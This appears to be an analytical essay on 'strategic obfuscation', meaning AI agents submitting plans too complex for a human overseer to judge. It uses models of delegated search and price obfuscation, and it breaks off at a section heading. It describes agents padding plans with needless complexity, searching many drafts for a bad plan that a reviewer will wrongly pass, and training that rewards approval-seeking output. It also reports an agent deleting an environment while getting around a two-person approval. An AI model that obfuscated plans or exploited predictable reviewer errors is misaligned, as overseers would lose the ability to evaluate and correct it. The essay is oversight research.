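# Strategic obfuscation: AI plans made too complex for an overseer to evaluate

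## What it means for a plan to be too complex to evaluate

Strategic obfuscation is the practice of making something harder to evaluate than it needs to be, because the difficulty brings an advantage. Economists have studied it mostly in firms that sell complicated products to consumers. The same worry applies to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps and often submit a plan for a person's approval before they start. If that person cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, they have to decide on some other basis, such as trust in the system or a habit of refusing. If they rely on trust, they may approve a confusing plan that they would have rejected had it been clear.

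### An agent, a manager and a plan

Suppose an AI agent studies a company's computer systems, which have grown untidily over fifteen years, and proposes to merge three customer databases into one, move forty internal services to a new cloud provider and shut down the old servers. The plan has 212 steps and fills ninety pages, with configuration files attached. A manager has an afternoon to approve or refuse it. A good plan would save the company a million dollars, but a bad one would look much the same, except that step 147 erases the old customer records before anybody has checked that the new copies are complete.

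The agent here is the *proposer*, the party that finds a plan and submits it for approval. The manager is the *overseer*, the party that evaluates the plan and accepts or rejects it. (Economists call the overseer a principal, a receiver or a consumer, depending on the model.)

Amazon's cloud business had an incident of roughly this kind in December 2025. Gizmodo, citing a Financial Times report based on anonymous employees' accounts, described a 13-hour outage after Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which it had found a problem. Amazon disputed parts of the story. According to TechTarget, the company acknowledged a single outage, in one service in one region, and blamed user error. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the employees said the agent got around this because it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.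 The case illustrates the stakes of such a plan, but it isn't evidence about plans that are hard to read, since apparently nobody evaluated this one.

Approval of whole plans matters more as agents take on longer jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action once the chains of action grow long and complex, and recommends human decisions at defined points. The plan is an obvious point for such a decision, and people do seem to use it. Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action. These are the company's own figures, and a rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different plan, but a rate this high does show that users are not approving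 plans automatically.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the progress and limits of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, meaning a value that the agent passes to a command. For example, step 147 of a plan might read "retire legacy storage", while the only danger is in a date setting that the plan doesn't show.

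Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Many drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small pieces that they could test. When they later reviewed the work, several assumed that the plan accurately reflected what the agent had done, because checking a plan is much easier than checking code. When the work was unfamiliar, they relied on trust. One developer who had never used a certain software library said that trusting the model was usually the only real option in such cases. The sample is narrow, since twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company. The developers were also experts who delegated fairly small tasks, so they were all better placed than a manager who has one afternoon to review a 212-step plan.

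### What complexity is and what it is not

*Complexity* here means anything about a plan that makes its quality take more effort for a particular overseer to judge, or makes the judgment less accurate. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) uses nearly the same definition. In that paper, a sender wants a certifier to approve a product, and more complexity makes precise understanding harder for the certifier. Unfamiliar terms, cross-references and conditional branches add complexity, as does length, so a two-page plan can be more complex than a twenty-page one.

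The definition says "this overseer" because whether a plan is too complex depends on the overseer's skill and available time. A database engineer might find the flaw in step 147 within an hour, while the manager could miss it after a week. Similarly, in *When competence hurts* (2017), a theoretical paper on persuasion, the precision of a message depends on the sender's effort, the complexity of the matter, and the receiver's competence.

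A plan's quality, meaning what it does for the company if carried out, is separate from its complexity. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a product's designer as choosing the two through separate actions. In its example of a financial product, quality is the net present value that an investor gets from it. Complexity depends on how many contingencies produce that value, or whether payments depend on indices that the investor has never heard of. Every combination of quality and complexity is possible, so the manager cannot judge a plan's quality by its length. "Switch off the old servers tonight and fix whatever breaks" is a simple but terrible plan, while a careful migration plan is long because it includes a way back from every step.

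*Added complexity* is complexity that the proposer puts in beyond what the plan's content needs. Perez-Richet and Prady describe a close counterpart, complexity inflation. They assume that a good product has a natural level of complexity, the level at which describing it takes the sender the least effort. Complexity inflation occurs when senders of both good and bad products go above that level. An academic idea, for instance, needs some conceptual apparatus, but an author can always build more around it. The agent in the example could split one data transfer into nine steps, refer to the same server by three names, and trigger the deletion from a configuration file that a script in an appendix loads.

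None of this requires a false statement or an omission. If the agent writes that the old records will stay in place and they will not, it has lied. If it leaves step 147 out of the document, it has omitted a fact. If it adds complexity instead, the document describes step 147 accurately, but the manager fails to see what the step does. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) uses a laboratory game to study this case. A sender learns a whole number from 1 to 10 and must report it truthfully, but may present it either as a single figure or as a string of up to 20 figures that add up to it. The long version is true and complete, and a receiver with enough time can always recover the number.

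This is why rules about honesty leave the problem standing. A ban on false statements does not touch a true but impenetrable plan. A duty to disclose everything may make matters worse, since it gives the proposer a respectable reason to submit ninety pages. (An agent can of course lie, omit and complicate in the same document. The remedies for each are different, which is the reason to separate them.)

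### Where the complexity comes from

An AI proposing a plan may make it complex on purpose. To do so, it would need some idea of what the overseer checks and a reason to avoid the check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect can choose plans, explanations or timing that keep a problem from being detected.

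Mitchell and her colleagues sketch how training can produce a similar result even if neither the developers nor the system intends it. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions, including approval. An alert overseer scrutinises a plan and sometimes withholds approval, whereas a tired one approves quickly if the rationale sounds fluent. When developers count both overseers' approvals as successes, training reinforces whatever the tired one let through, and the system drifts towards output that discourages scrutiny. The drift requires only a gap between what developers measure (approval) and what they care about (a correct action that somebody has properly examined). A company could cause the same drift without any training by keeping the agents whose plans tend to be approved and dropping the rest.

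Mitchell and colleagues conjecture that a feedback loop may exist, but they do not measure one. They expect agents to drift towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which is closer to omission than to complexity. Training should favour dense plans over thin ones if overseers approve plans they cannot follow, but not if they send those plans back. One of the monitoring tools they propose would cover both possibilities by tracking whether an agent's style becomes easier to skim, or longer and denser, as its users tire.

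A plan may also be complex because the problem requires it. Moving forty services that depend on one another in undocumented ways takes more than five steps. Jin and colleagues likewise allow that some firms' disclosures are "complex by necessity" because the firms have to give very detailed information.

In all of these cases the manager sees the same ninety pages. Asriyan and colleagues assume in their model that the consumer observes how complex a product is, but not whether the complexity is natural or the designer's doing. This was one reason Jin and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment, since in real markets an outsider can hardly tell necessary complexity from strategic complexity. Asking the agent is not much help, because an agent with a reason to obfuscate has the same reason to give a soothing explanation, and even without one its account may be wrong. A developer in the study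 by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something in about 10% of cases, and added that it sounded very confident throughout. A simpler plan of equal quality would settle the question, but the manager doesn't have one, and the company had given the job of finding plans to the agent.

The overseer's decision can therefore depend only on how hard the plan is to judge and on what the overseer knows about such plans in general, not on where the complexity came from. Economic models of deliberate complexity can also apply to an AI system that has no real intentions, provided that training or selection favours whatever wins approval, because the models require a payoff but not a motive.

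### Deciding with an unreliable check

When the check on a plan is unreliable, an overseer can use Bayes' rule, the standard tool for revising a probability in light of evidence, to help decide what to do. For each possibility, the overseer multiplies how likely it was beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Each product's share of the total of all the products is that possibility's new probability.

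Suppose that of every 100 plans like this one, 70 are good and 30 are bad. The overseer's *prior*, written μ, is the probability before any checking that the plan is good, so here μ = 0.7. The overseer then checks the plan. The *evaluation noise*, written χ, is the probability that this check gives the wrong verdict. It ranges from 0, for a perfect check, to 1/2, for a check no better than a coin toss. A more complex plan is harder to judge, so its χ is higher.

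With χ = 0.1, the check passes 63 of the 70 good plans and wrongly passes 3 of the 30 bad ones. That makes 66 favourable verdicts, of which 63 are right, so a plan that passes is good with probability 63/66, or about 95%. Of the 34 plans that fail the check, 7 are good, or about 21%. The same arithmetic at other noise levels gives:

| Evaluation noise (χ) | Chance the plan is good after a favourable verdict | Chance the plan is good after an unfavourable verdict |
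|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% |

As noise rises, both columns close in on the prior. At χ = 0.5 the manager has spent an afternoon and knows nothing new.

A probability alone does not settle whether to accept. The *acceptance bar*, written ω, is the lowest probability of a good plan at which accepting beats the overseer's alternative. If p is the probability that the plan is good, accepting is worth p times the value of a good plan plus (1 − p) times the value of a bad one. Setting that equal to the outside option, which is what the overseer gets by refusing, and solving for p gives the formula in Asriyan and colleagues' model:

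ω = (outside option − value of a bad plan) / (value of a good plan − value of a bad plan)

If refusal is worth nothing, a good plan gains one million dollars and a bad plan loses one million, the bar is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. This manager's prior of 0.7 is above the bar, so the manager would approve a plan even if the check revealed nothing about it. Such an overseer is *accept-leaning*. If the records at risk were worth more, so that a bad plan lost four million, the bar would rise to 4/5. The same manager with the same prior would then be *reject-leaning*, and would refuse a plan if the check revealed nothing about it.

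High noise affects the two managers in opposite ways. At χ = 0.1 both follow the verdict, and 3 of the 30 bad plans get through. At χ = 0.4 the accept-leaning manager approves everything, including all 30 bad plans, because even after an unfavourable verdict there is a 61% chance that the plan is good, which is above the manager's threshold of 0.5. The reject-leaning manager refuses everything at χ = 0.4, because even after a favourable verdict the chance is only 78%, below the threshold of 0.8. No bad plan gets through, but the company loses all 70 good ones. The verdict stops mattering once χ passes 0.3 for the first manager and about 0.37 for the second. A plan can usefully be called too complex to evaluate when the noise is so high that the manager would make the same decision whatever the verdict.

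The example is simplified. It assumes that plans are either good or bad and that the check is equally likely to err in both directions, whereas a tired reader probably misses flaws more often than they imagine them. It also assumes that complexity is unrelated to quality. If bad plans tend to be more complex, the overseer should lower the prior that a ninety-page plan is good before reading it. Asriyan and colleagues include that step. How far to lower the prior is not obvious, though, because a hard problem can also produce a ninety-page plan. *When competence hurts* argues that a noisy message need not be bad news when the matter itself may be complex and the receiver's ability is uncertain.

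The discussion so far has taken the noise as given, but a proposer that wants approval whatever the plan's quality may be able to influence it. Economic models of complexity work out when such a proposer gains by making the overseer's check less accurate. The overseer's response matters at least as much. The known guarantees for delegated search, in which an agent looks through options and proposes one for the principal to accept or reject, assume that the principal can judge the proposal. Real overseers may misjudge the plan, their own ability to read it, or the proposer's reasons for writing it that way. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists similar open problems: what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal, whether limiting the form of its messages would make it reveal more, and how well the models hold up under errors and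 limited rationality. The manager needs to know whether the agent gains from the ninety pages, which of the manager's own judgements fails if it does, and whether it would help more to demand a simpler plan, to refuse what nobody in the company can follow, or to get help reading it.

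## What delegated search assumes about the overseer's judgement

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) proves that a principal can leave the searching to an agent with very different interests and still expect at least half of what the principal would get by searching alone. The principal has to announce beforehand which proposals it will accept and then stick to that rule. It must also be able to tell how good a proposal is, and a complex plan undermines that ability.

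### The model and its guarantee

The underlying model comes from *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010). In it, a principal decides which projects an agent may choose and can verify the chosen project's characteristics, but does not know which other projects were available. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), an annotated reading list, credits Armstrong and Vickers with the first version in which the agent picks from separate options. Earlier work, beginning with Bengt Holmström's dissertation in the 1970s, mostly had the agent choose a point on a continuous scale.

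Kleinberg and Kleinberg's version, with the overseer as principal and the proposer as agent, runs as follows:

1. The overseer announces an *eligible set*, the plans that it will accept.
2. The proposer draws n plans independently from the same distribution. Each plan has a value x to the overseer and a value y to the proposer.
3. The proposer submits one plan. The overseer never sees the other n − 1.
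4. The overseer observes the submitted plan's x and accepts the plan if it is eligible. Otherwise both sides get zero.

The overseer can't pay the proposer, so it can influence the proposer only by refusing plans. Without a rule, the proposer would submit the plan with the highest y, and the overseer would get whatever x came with it.

Limiting the proposer to one submission looks restrictive, but the overseer loses nothing by it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a single proposal with a suitable eligible set can reproduce the outcome of any more elaborate procedure. (An overseer who could cheaply verify every plan, and who knew how many there were, could of course demand all of them and take the best.)

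Let M be the value to the overseer of the best of the n plans. The paper's main theorem is that, for a suitable threshold θ, an overseer who accepts only plans with x above θ expects at least half of E[M], the average value of M, however x and y are related. If x and y are independent, and neither takes any single value with positive probability, the factor improves from 2 to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so the overseer keeps at least 63%. An overseer who can also observe y does better still by requiring a higher x from plans that the proposer values highly. This secures about 74.5% when n is large. The same factor of 2 holds in a second model, in which both sides know the options and the proposer pays to find out which are feasible.

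To set the threshold, the overseer must know n and the distribution of x, though not y. This is already a fair amount to know. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single agent, no rule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee any fixed fraction of E[M].

### Why the overseer can keep half

The proof uses an old problem about gambling. A gambler who can keep only one of n prizes sees them one at a time and must take or permanently reject each before seeing the next. A prophet who knows all the prizes in advance takes the largest. A *prophet inequality* bounds how far the gambler falls behind the prophet on average. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

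Delegated search is equivalent to the gambler's problem. The proposer will submit the eligible plan it likes best. If its plans are ranked by y, with its favourite first, that is the first eligible plan, so the overseer gets exactly what a gambler would get by going through the plans in that order and stopping at the first one above θ. The proposer's preferences affect only the order of the plans, and the gambler's bound holds for any order.

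The argument for one half takes a few lines. Choose θ so that M exceeds it with probability 1/2 (values that tie with θ need a little extra care). Write (x − θ)⁺ for the amount by which a plan exceeds θ, counting it as zero if the plan falls short. The best plan cannot be worth more than θ plus all of these excesses added together, so:

E[M] ≤ θ + the sum of E[(x − θ)⁺] over the n plans

With probability 1/2, at least one plan is eligible and the overseer receives at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to the overseer's expected value. For any given plan, there is also a probability of at least 1/2 that no other plan is eligible. The proposer must then submit that plan if it is eligible, whatever its own preferences, so the overseer also receives at least half of each plan's expected excess. Adding these excesses to θ/2 gives at least half of the right-hand side, and therefore at least half of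 E[M].

If a plan worth less than θ can pass, the overseer can no longer be sure that an accepted plan is worth at least θ. A proposer with one good plan and nine bad ones also no longer has to submit the good one if a bad one will pass.

Even with perfect judgement, no rule for accepting plans can guarantee the overseer more than half of what they would expect from searching alone. In a simplified version of Kleinberg and Kleinberg's example, almost every plan is worth 1 to the overseer, but there is a 1% chance that the search finds a plan worth 100. The proposer prefers the ordinary plans. An overseer searching alone would expect about 2, with 1 from the ordinary plans and 1 from the chance of 100. An overseer who accepts ordinary plans will nearly always get one, and so expects about 1. An overseer who accepts only the rare plan also expects about 1, because they usually get nothing.

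### Ten plans and a threshold

Suppose the manager's agent drafts ten migration plans. Each plan's value to the company is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent's ranking is unrelated to that value. A manager who could search alone would choose the best of the ten, worth 10/11 (about 0.91) on average, while a manager who accepts whatever arrives gets the agent's favourite, worth 0.5 on average.

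Now suppose the manager announces a threshold of 0.75. The chance that all ten plans fall short is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the agent submits a plan worth between 0.75 and 1, or 0.875 on average. The manager's expected value is 0.94 × 0.875, or about 0.83. That is most of what the manager would get by searching alone, even though the agent doesn't care about x.

The threshold of 0.75 is close to the best one for this case, which is about 0.73. The proof uses a much higher threshold, 0.93, which M exceeds half the time. A manager who used that threshold would get only 0.48, slightly less than by accepting everything, but still more than half of 0.91, as the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees a minimum for the worst case, and a manager who knows more about the plans can usually do better than the rule used in the proof.

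The threshold helps even more when the agent's interests conflict with the manager's. Suppose y = 1 − x, so the agent prefers whichever plan is worst for the company. With no rule, the agent submits the worst of the ten plans, worth about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.75, it submits the worst plan that qualifies, and the manager gets about 0.78.

### Refusing plans that are worth having

A manager with a threshold of 0.75 deliberately turns down a plan worth 0.6, although 0.6 is better than nothing. In a working-paper version of their article, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain why, using company mergers as an example. Firms choose which merger to propose, and they will propose the most profitable one that the regulator allows. A regulator who wants to maximise total welfare may therefore do better with a stricter rule than allowing any merger that raises it. For example, allowing only mergers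 that leave consumers no worse off can push a firm towards a merger that is better overall. However, the regulator will sometimes block a beneficial merger when the firm had no alternative to offer.

They show that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule always forbids some projects that the principal would like to have. A rule that allows every project of any benefit to the principal can be improved by raising the minimum benefit slightly. The principal then loses only projects that were barely worth having, and the agent sometimes switches to another project, which will usually be worth a good deal more to the principal.

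The bar should also rise with the number of projects the agent can choose from. In one worked case, projects are worth anything from −1 to 1 to the principal, and the principal gives no weight to the agent's gains. For the project the agent would like best, the bar is 1/3 if the agent has two projects on average and about 0.93 if it has fifty.

A rule like this requires *commitment*, the overseer's ability to fix an acceptance rule in advance and keep to it when breaking it would pay. Armstrong and Vickers point out that without it, a principal who hears that the agent has no permitted project may be tempted to "renegotiate" and widen the permitted set. In the example with ten plans, the manager faces this temptation about 6% of the time. No plan clears the bar, yet the best of the ten is still worth 0.68 on average. If the agent expects the manager to give way, it has no reason to look past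 its favourite plan in the other 94% of cases either. The manager is back to accepting anything better than the outside option, and the expected value drops from 0.83 to 0.5. (An agent that can keep resubmitting puts the manager's resolve under more strain than this model does.)

Commitment and good judgement are separate requirements. A manager who reads plans perfectly may still give in instead of keeping to a rule, and keeping to the rule does not prevent a manager from misreading every plan.

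### When the overseer makes mistakes

So far the manager has always known x. Suppose now that 30% of the plans below the threshold look good enough to pass, and that the agent knows which ones. To keep things simple, every plan above the threshold still passes.

Of all the plans the agent might draw, 25% pass because they are good, and another 22.5% (30% of the remaining 75%) pass by mistake. The good plans are worth 0.875 on average, and those that pass by mistake are worth 0.375. The agent submits the plan it likes best from the combined group. Because its preferences are unrelated to x, the manager can expect the group's average value, about 0.64. The mistakes therefore remove more than half of the threshold's benefit over accepting everything.

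Most of this damage comes from the agent knowing which bad plans the manager will mistakenly approve. Suppose the manager misjudges bad plans just as often, but the agent cannot tell in advance which ones will be approved. Suppose also that the agent's own values y are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The manager now has a 70% chance of refusing a bad plan, so the agent will usually prefer a good plan that is sure to be approved. The manager's expected value is then about 0.77.

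If interests conflict, the agent doesn't pick at random from the plans that pass. It picks the worst of them:

| The manager's rule | Agent's taste unrelated to x | Agent prefers low x |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Accept anything | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Threshold of 0.75, no mistakes | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Threshold of 0.75, 30% of bad plans pass and the agent knows which | 0.64 | 0.29 |

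Setting a stricter bar doesn't help. If 30% of the plans below the bar pass wherever the manager sets it, raising it to 0.9 lowers the value in the unrelated case from 0.64 to about 0.58, because fewer plans deserve to pass and more can pass by mistake. The best possible bar yields only about 0.65.

When interests conflict, a larger search hurts a manager who makes mistakes. If the agent drafts fifty plans instead of ten, a manager who makes no mistakes still gets about 0.77, but one who lets 30% of bad plans through gets about 0.07. This is because fifty plans almost always include one that is both terrible and convincing.

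Much smaller error rates can cause the same problem. Suppose the manager has a 5% chance of misjudging each bad plan, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n bad plans would pass is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten plans and 92% for fifty. An agent that can predict the manager's verdicts would therefore have a 92% chance of finding a plan that passes among fifty bad ones. Fifty is a realistic number because software agents can draft alternatives quickly. The agent might learn to predict verdicts from past decisions or by running its own copy of the review. Training that rewards approval may have the same effect even if the agent doesn't predict verdicts.

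This also invalidates the usual Bayesian calculation for an unreliable check. With a prior of 0.7 and evaluation noise of 5%, a favourable verdict would normally give a 98% probability that the plan is good. But if each of the 30 bad plans in every 100 comes from an agent that searched fifty bad candidates for one that would pass, about 28 of the 30 now pass, instead of one or two. The probability after a favourable verdict is then only 71%, barely above the prior. A company that measured the manager's error rate on randomly chosen plans would find 5% and wrongly conclude that the check was reliable.

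### Which failures destroy the guarantee

Economists have long known that delegated search depends heavily on verifying the proposal. Armstrong and Vickers state in a footnote that the outcome of a project may be uncertain when the agent chooses it, but the principal and the agent must have the same information about it. So the manager need not foresee whether the migration will succeed, but must know what step 147 does if the agent knows.

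Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delegation with Costly Inspection* that the result can be arbitrarily bad if the principal takes the agent's word for a proposal's value. The usual defence is that carrying out the proposal exposes a false claim, so an agent that fears for its reputation has reason to be honest. They doubt that this works for one-off decisions or where verification is expensive. Later discovery would also be little help to a manager who learns what step 147 did only after the old records are gone.

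Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, examine a principal who cannot verify values at all and can only allow or forbid whole options in advance. In their example there are n options, each worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise worth nothing. The agent prefers some options so strongly that it always picks its favourite of those allowed, regardless of their value to the principal. With ten options, a principal who could see the values would expect about 0.65, but delegation yields only about 0.1 whatever the principal allows. With fifty options the figures are about 0.64 and 0.02, and the ratio keeps falling towards zero as n grows, so delegation cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of what the principal could get by seeing the values.

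They also have a more hopeful result for cases where the options' values are independent and the principal knows how far the agent's preference for each option departs from its own. The principal can then ban the options where the gap is too large, and the best rule of this kind secures at least a third of what the best fixed menu of options would. For instance, a firm that cannot judge machinery can still cap the price when its operator chooses a machine. But a third of the best menu's value may be very little, as in the example with fifty options.

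A manager reading a complex plan can usually verify it partly, but not perfectly. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee relies on five assumptions about the overseer that complexity can break, and some of these failures are much worse than others.

1. The overseer measures x accurately. Small errors only weaken the guarantee. Suppose the manager's estimate is never off by more than 0.05. The theorem then applies to the estimates instead of the true values, and an accepted plan is worth at most 0.05 less than it seems. The guaranteed floor falls by 0.075 at most, from about 0.45 to 0.38 in the example with ten plans, even if the agent knows every error in advance. Large errors are far more dangerous, even rare ones, because the agent can search for them. They can also do harm that the model leaves out. It gives every plan a value of at least zero, which is harmless while the overseer can recognise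 a damaging plan and refuse it. A manager who misses the deletion in step 147 could lose far more than the value of the plan.

2. The overseer's accuracy does not depend on the proposer. If the agent can make a bad plan harder to read, the 30% in the example is no longer a fixed property of the manager. The agent can push it up for the plans it wants approved. If it could get any plan through, the manager would be no better off than with no rule at all. This failure destroys the guarantee unless the overseer can limit how hard plans are to read, or respond to the difficulty itself.

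3. The overseer's errors are unrelated to the proposer's search. An agent that cannot predict the mistakes gains little from them, as the figure of 0.77 shows. Once it can predict them, the guarantee is gone, and open conflict is not even necessary if good plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 500 is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, and the agent's taste is unrelated to x. It drafts 500 plans, and the manager wrongly passes 5% of the worthless ones. With perfect judgement the manager would get about 0.63. With these mistakes the manager gets about 0.04, because worthless plans that pass outnumber good ones by about 25 to one.

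4. The overseer knows when it has not understood. A manager who recognises an unreadable plan can treat it as ineligible. The theorem then applies to the readable plans, and the manager keeps at least half of the expected value of the best of those. This could be a heavy loss if the best plans are complex by necessity, but it is still a guarantee. A manager who feels sure of having understood when that isn't so has no such protection, and the misunderstanding becomes another large error for the agent to find. How often people make this mistake is a question for experiments.

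5. The overseer has enough attention for every proposal. Running short of it does less damage than one might expect. A manager who has time for half of the proposals, chosen at random, and refuses the rest keeps half of the value. Hajiaghayi and colleagues treat attention as a price, which the principal pays to learn an option's true value. They compare two simple policies. One is to choose the option with the best average value without inspecting anything. The other is to announce a threshold, let the agent propose, and inspect the proposal. If consulting the agent is free, the better of these two policies secures at least a third of what the best possible arrangement would yield at the same inspection costs. A third is less impressive than it sounds, since when inspection is expensive, even the best arrangement can fall far short of what the principal would get by seeing every value for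 free.

The result on costly inspection still assumes that a principal who inspects a plan learns the truth, and that the agent can't influence how much inspecting reduces the principal's payoff. In the example with ten plans, suppose reading a plan takes 0.1 off the manager's payoff. With the threshold at 0.75, the manager's expected value falls from 0.83 to about 0.73, and reading is still well worth it. If the reduction is above about 0.35, the manager does better to approve the agent's favourite plan unread. An agent that can decide how long the plan takes to read can push the reduction past that point.

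## How firms profit from complex prices and products

An agent that can decide how long its plan takes to read is in much the same position as a bank that decides how many separate fees to attach to an account. Economists have studied the bank for longer, and they were puzzled that complicated offers survive at all. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each made the classic argument that buyers should assume a firm that is hard to understand has something to hide. Honest firms would then make themselves clear, and the others would lose their customers.

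Firms as a group gain when shopping is difficult, because buyers who compare fewer offers pay higher prices. But Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, ask why firms that could agree to confuse their customers would not simply agree on a high price. A good explanation of obfuscation therefore has to show that a single firm gains by being confusing even when its rivals are free to be clear.

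### Making the next search costlier

In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, several firms sell the same product. Some buyers learn every price instantly, but the rest have to spend time at each firm to learn its price. Some of that time is unavoidable, such as driving to the shop or loading a web page, but the firm can add more, for instance with extra screens or a long talk with a salesperson. Buyers find out how much time a firm has added only when they visit it, but they know roughly what to expect and decide sensibly whether to keep looking.

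The first version of the model assumes that search costs are *convex*, meaning each further hour of shopping is more unpleasant than the one before. Suppose t hours of shopping cost a buyer the equivalent of 10t² dollars. If every visit takes an hour, the first visit costs $10 and the second adds $30.

Firms in this market charge different prices, since a rival could undercut any price that everyone shared. A firm at the top of the price range can then reason as follows:

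1. Buyers who know all the prices will never choose this firm. Its only customers are slow searchers who happened to visit it first.
2. If search is cheap, the top price is the one at which such a customer is only just willing to buy instead of visiting another firm.
3. The firm raises its price slightly and also makes its visit slightly longer. The longer visit uses up some of the customer's patience, so another visit now costs more, and the customer still buys.
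4. Every firm at the top of the range has the same opportunity, so the range stretches until the highest price is the one a monopolist would charge.

This works even if shoppers' time costs are only slightly convex, because a small price increase requires only a small drop in their patience. A firm that adds no delays also benefits, because its rivals' delays keep its customers from shopping around.

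So faster shopping does not necessarily lower prices. Suppose a customer who has seen the highest price would save $30 on average by visiting one more firm. With the costs above, a visit has to take at least an hour to keep that customer from leaving. If a visit unavoidably takes an hour, firms have no need to make it longer. If the internet then cuts the unavoidable time to 15 minutes, a second visit would cost the customer less than $2, so firms add 45 minutes. Visits then take as long as before, and prices stay the same.

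Ellison and Wolitzky prove that, as long as buyers are willing to make a first visit, reducing the unavoidable time has no effect on the range of prices. Buyers may still end up better off, because the same prices can occur with more or less added time.

The complete offset depends on added time costing the firm nothing. If it does cost the firm something, because confused customers call with questions or a manufacturer has to relabel mattresses for each shop, the highest price can stay below the monopoly price. The firms with the lowest prices then add no time, and the firm with the highest price adds the most. Among the firms in between, one may charge more than another and obfuscate less, as Ellison and Wolitzky show in an example with four firms, so a buyer cannot always infer a high price from a slow visit.

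Other assumptions give a more hopeful answer. Janssen and Kasinger (2021), in *Obfuscation and Rational Inattention in Digitalized Markets*, model two firms whose buyers choose how closely to look at prices, where an obfuscated market is less likely when information is easier to obtain. They also document that mobile phone subscriptions in Sweden became simpler and cheaper over two decades, although many other things in that market changed too.

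Ellison and Wolitzky's second version replaces the assumption that buyers tire with the assumption that they don't know how long it should take to learn a price. Suppose a homeowner spends three hours discussing a new kitchen before the first contractor gives a price. The homeowner can't tell how much of that time the job required, and may conclude that other contractors will take just as long.

This can work even on a homeowner who knows that contractors drag out their pricing and allows for the usual delay. If a contractor delayed less than usual, the kitchen would look quick to price, and the homeowner would ask someone else for a quote. Every contractor therefore has to keep up the delay, although it misleads nobody on average. Economists call this *signal-jamming*.

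The delay is also usually longer than it needs to be, because contractors have to add enough time to deter a second visit even when the job turns out to be as quick to price as possible. This excess can become so large that buyers would not make even a first visit if prices were also high. Contractors then have to charge less, but the lost time still leaves buyers worse off.

### Keeping buyers uninformed

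In both versions, a buyer who puts in the time learns the exact price. In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, Carlin (2009) studies buyers who never learn it. He wanted to explain why identical financial products sell at different prices, and why those prices stay above cost even when many firms compete.

Carlin assumes that more complex prices leave a larger share of buyers uninformed. Informed buyers go to the cheapest firm, while uninformed buyers in effect choose at random. Suppose two firms compete for 100 buyers, and one makes $10 profit on each sale while the other makes $6. If 40 buyers are uninformed, the expensive firm gets half of them and earns $200. The cheap firm gets the other 20 and all 60 informed buyers, and earns $480. If the expensive firm complicates its prices until 60 buyers are uninformed, it sells to 30 buyers and earns $300, while the cheap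 firm's profit falls to $420.

The firm with the higher price therefore wants complexity, while its cheaper rival wants buyers to be able to compare prices clearly. Prices also can't settle at cost, where no firm makes a profit, because a firm could charge a little more and still sell to some uninformed buyers.

Carlin's model, as Ellison and Wolitzky describe it, assumes that buyers observe something like the average complexity of the whole market but not how much any single firm contributed, so they can't avoid the firm responsible. This assumption matters a great deal for overseers because it doesn't hold for someone like the manager with the ninety-page migration plan, who knows exactly which agent wrote it.

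### Charges that buyers do not think of

Gabaix and Laibson's 2006 model relies instead on buyers who choose a product without thinking about what it will cost to use. The standard example is a printer that needs expensive ink. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and the maker later earns $40 from each buyer who pays its full price for ink. A buyer who thinks ahead can avoid that markup with $5 worth of effort, such as finding another supplier. Half of the buyers are *naive* and don't think about ink until they run out.

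1. Half the buyers bring in $40 later, so the average buyer is worth an extra $20. Competing firms cut the printer's price to $80 to attract them.
2. Naive buyers end up paying $120. Buyers who think ahead pay $80 plus $5 of trouble.
3. An honest rival could sell the printer for $100 with ink at cost, and warn everyone about the usual price of ink. But a naive buyer who understands the warning will see that the best deal is to buy the $80 printer and avoid the ink. The rival has educated the public and sold nothing.

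The firms in this example end up no richer, because they spend everything they earn from naive buyers on attracting customers. But the hidden charge remains, because no competitor gains by exposing it.

The result requires enough naive buyers. If only one buyer in ten were naive, the printer would cost $96 and a buyer who avoided the markup would pay $101 in total, so the honest rival's offer of $100 would win. *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* reports a similar pattern in a model of banks, which hide their add-on prices from everybody when the naive share is very large and reveal them to everybody when it is very small. In between, banks that can tell their customers apart treat them differently. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2015) finds that data on customers' past behaviour is highly valuable to competing firms only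 if it shows which customers are naive.

### Why competition can increase complexity

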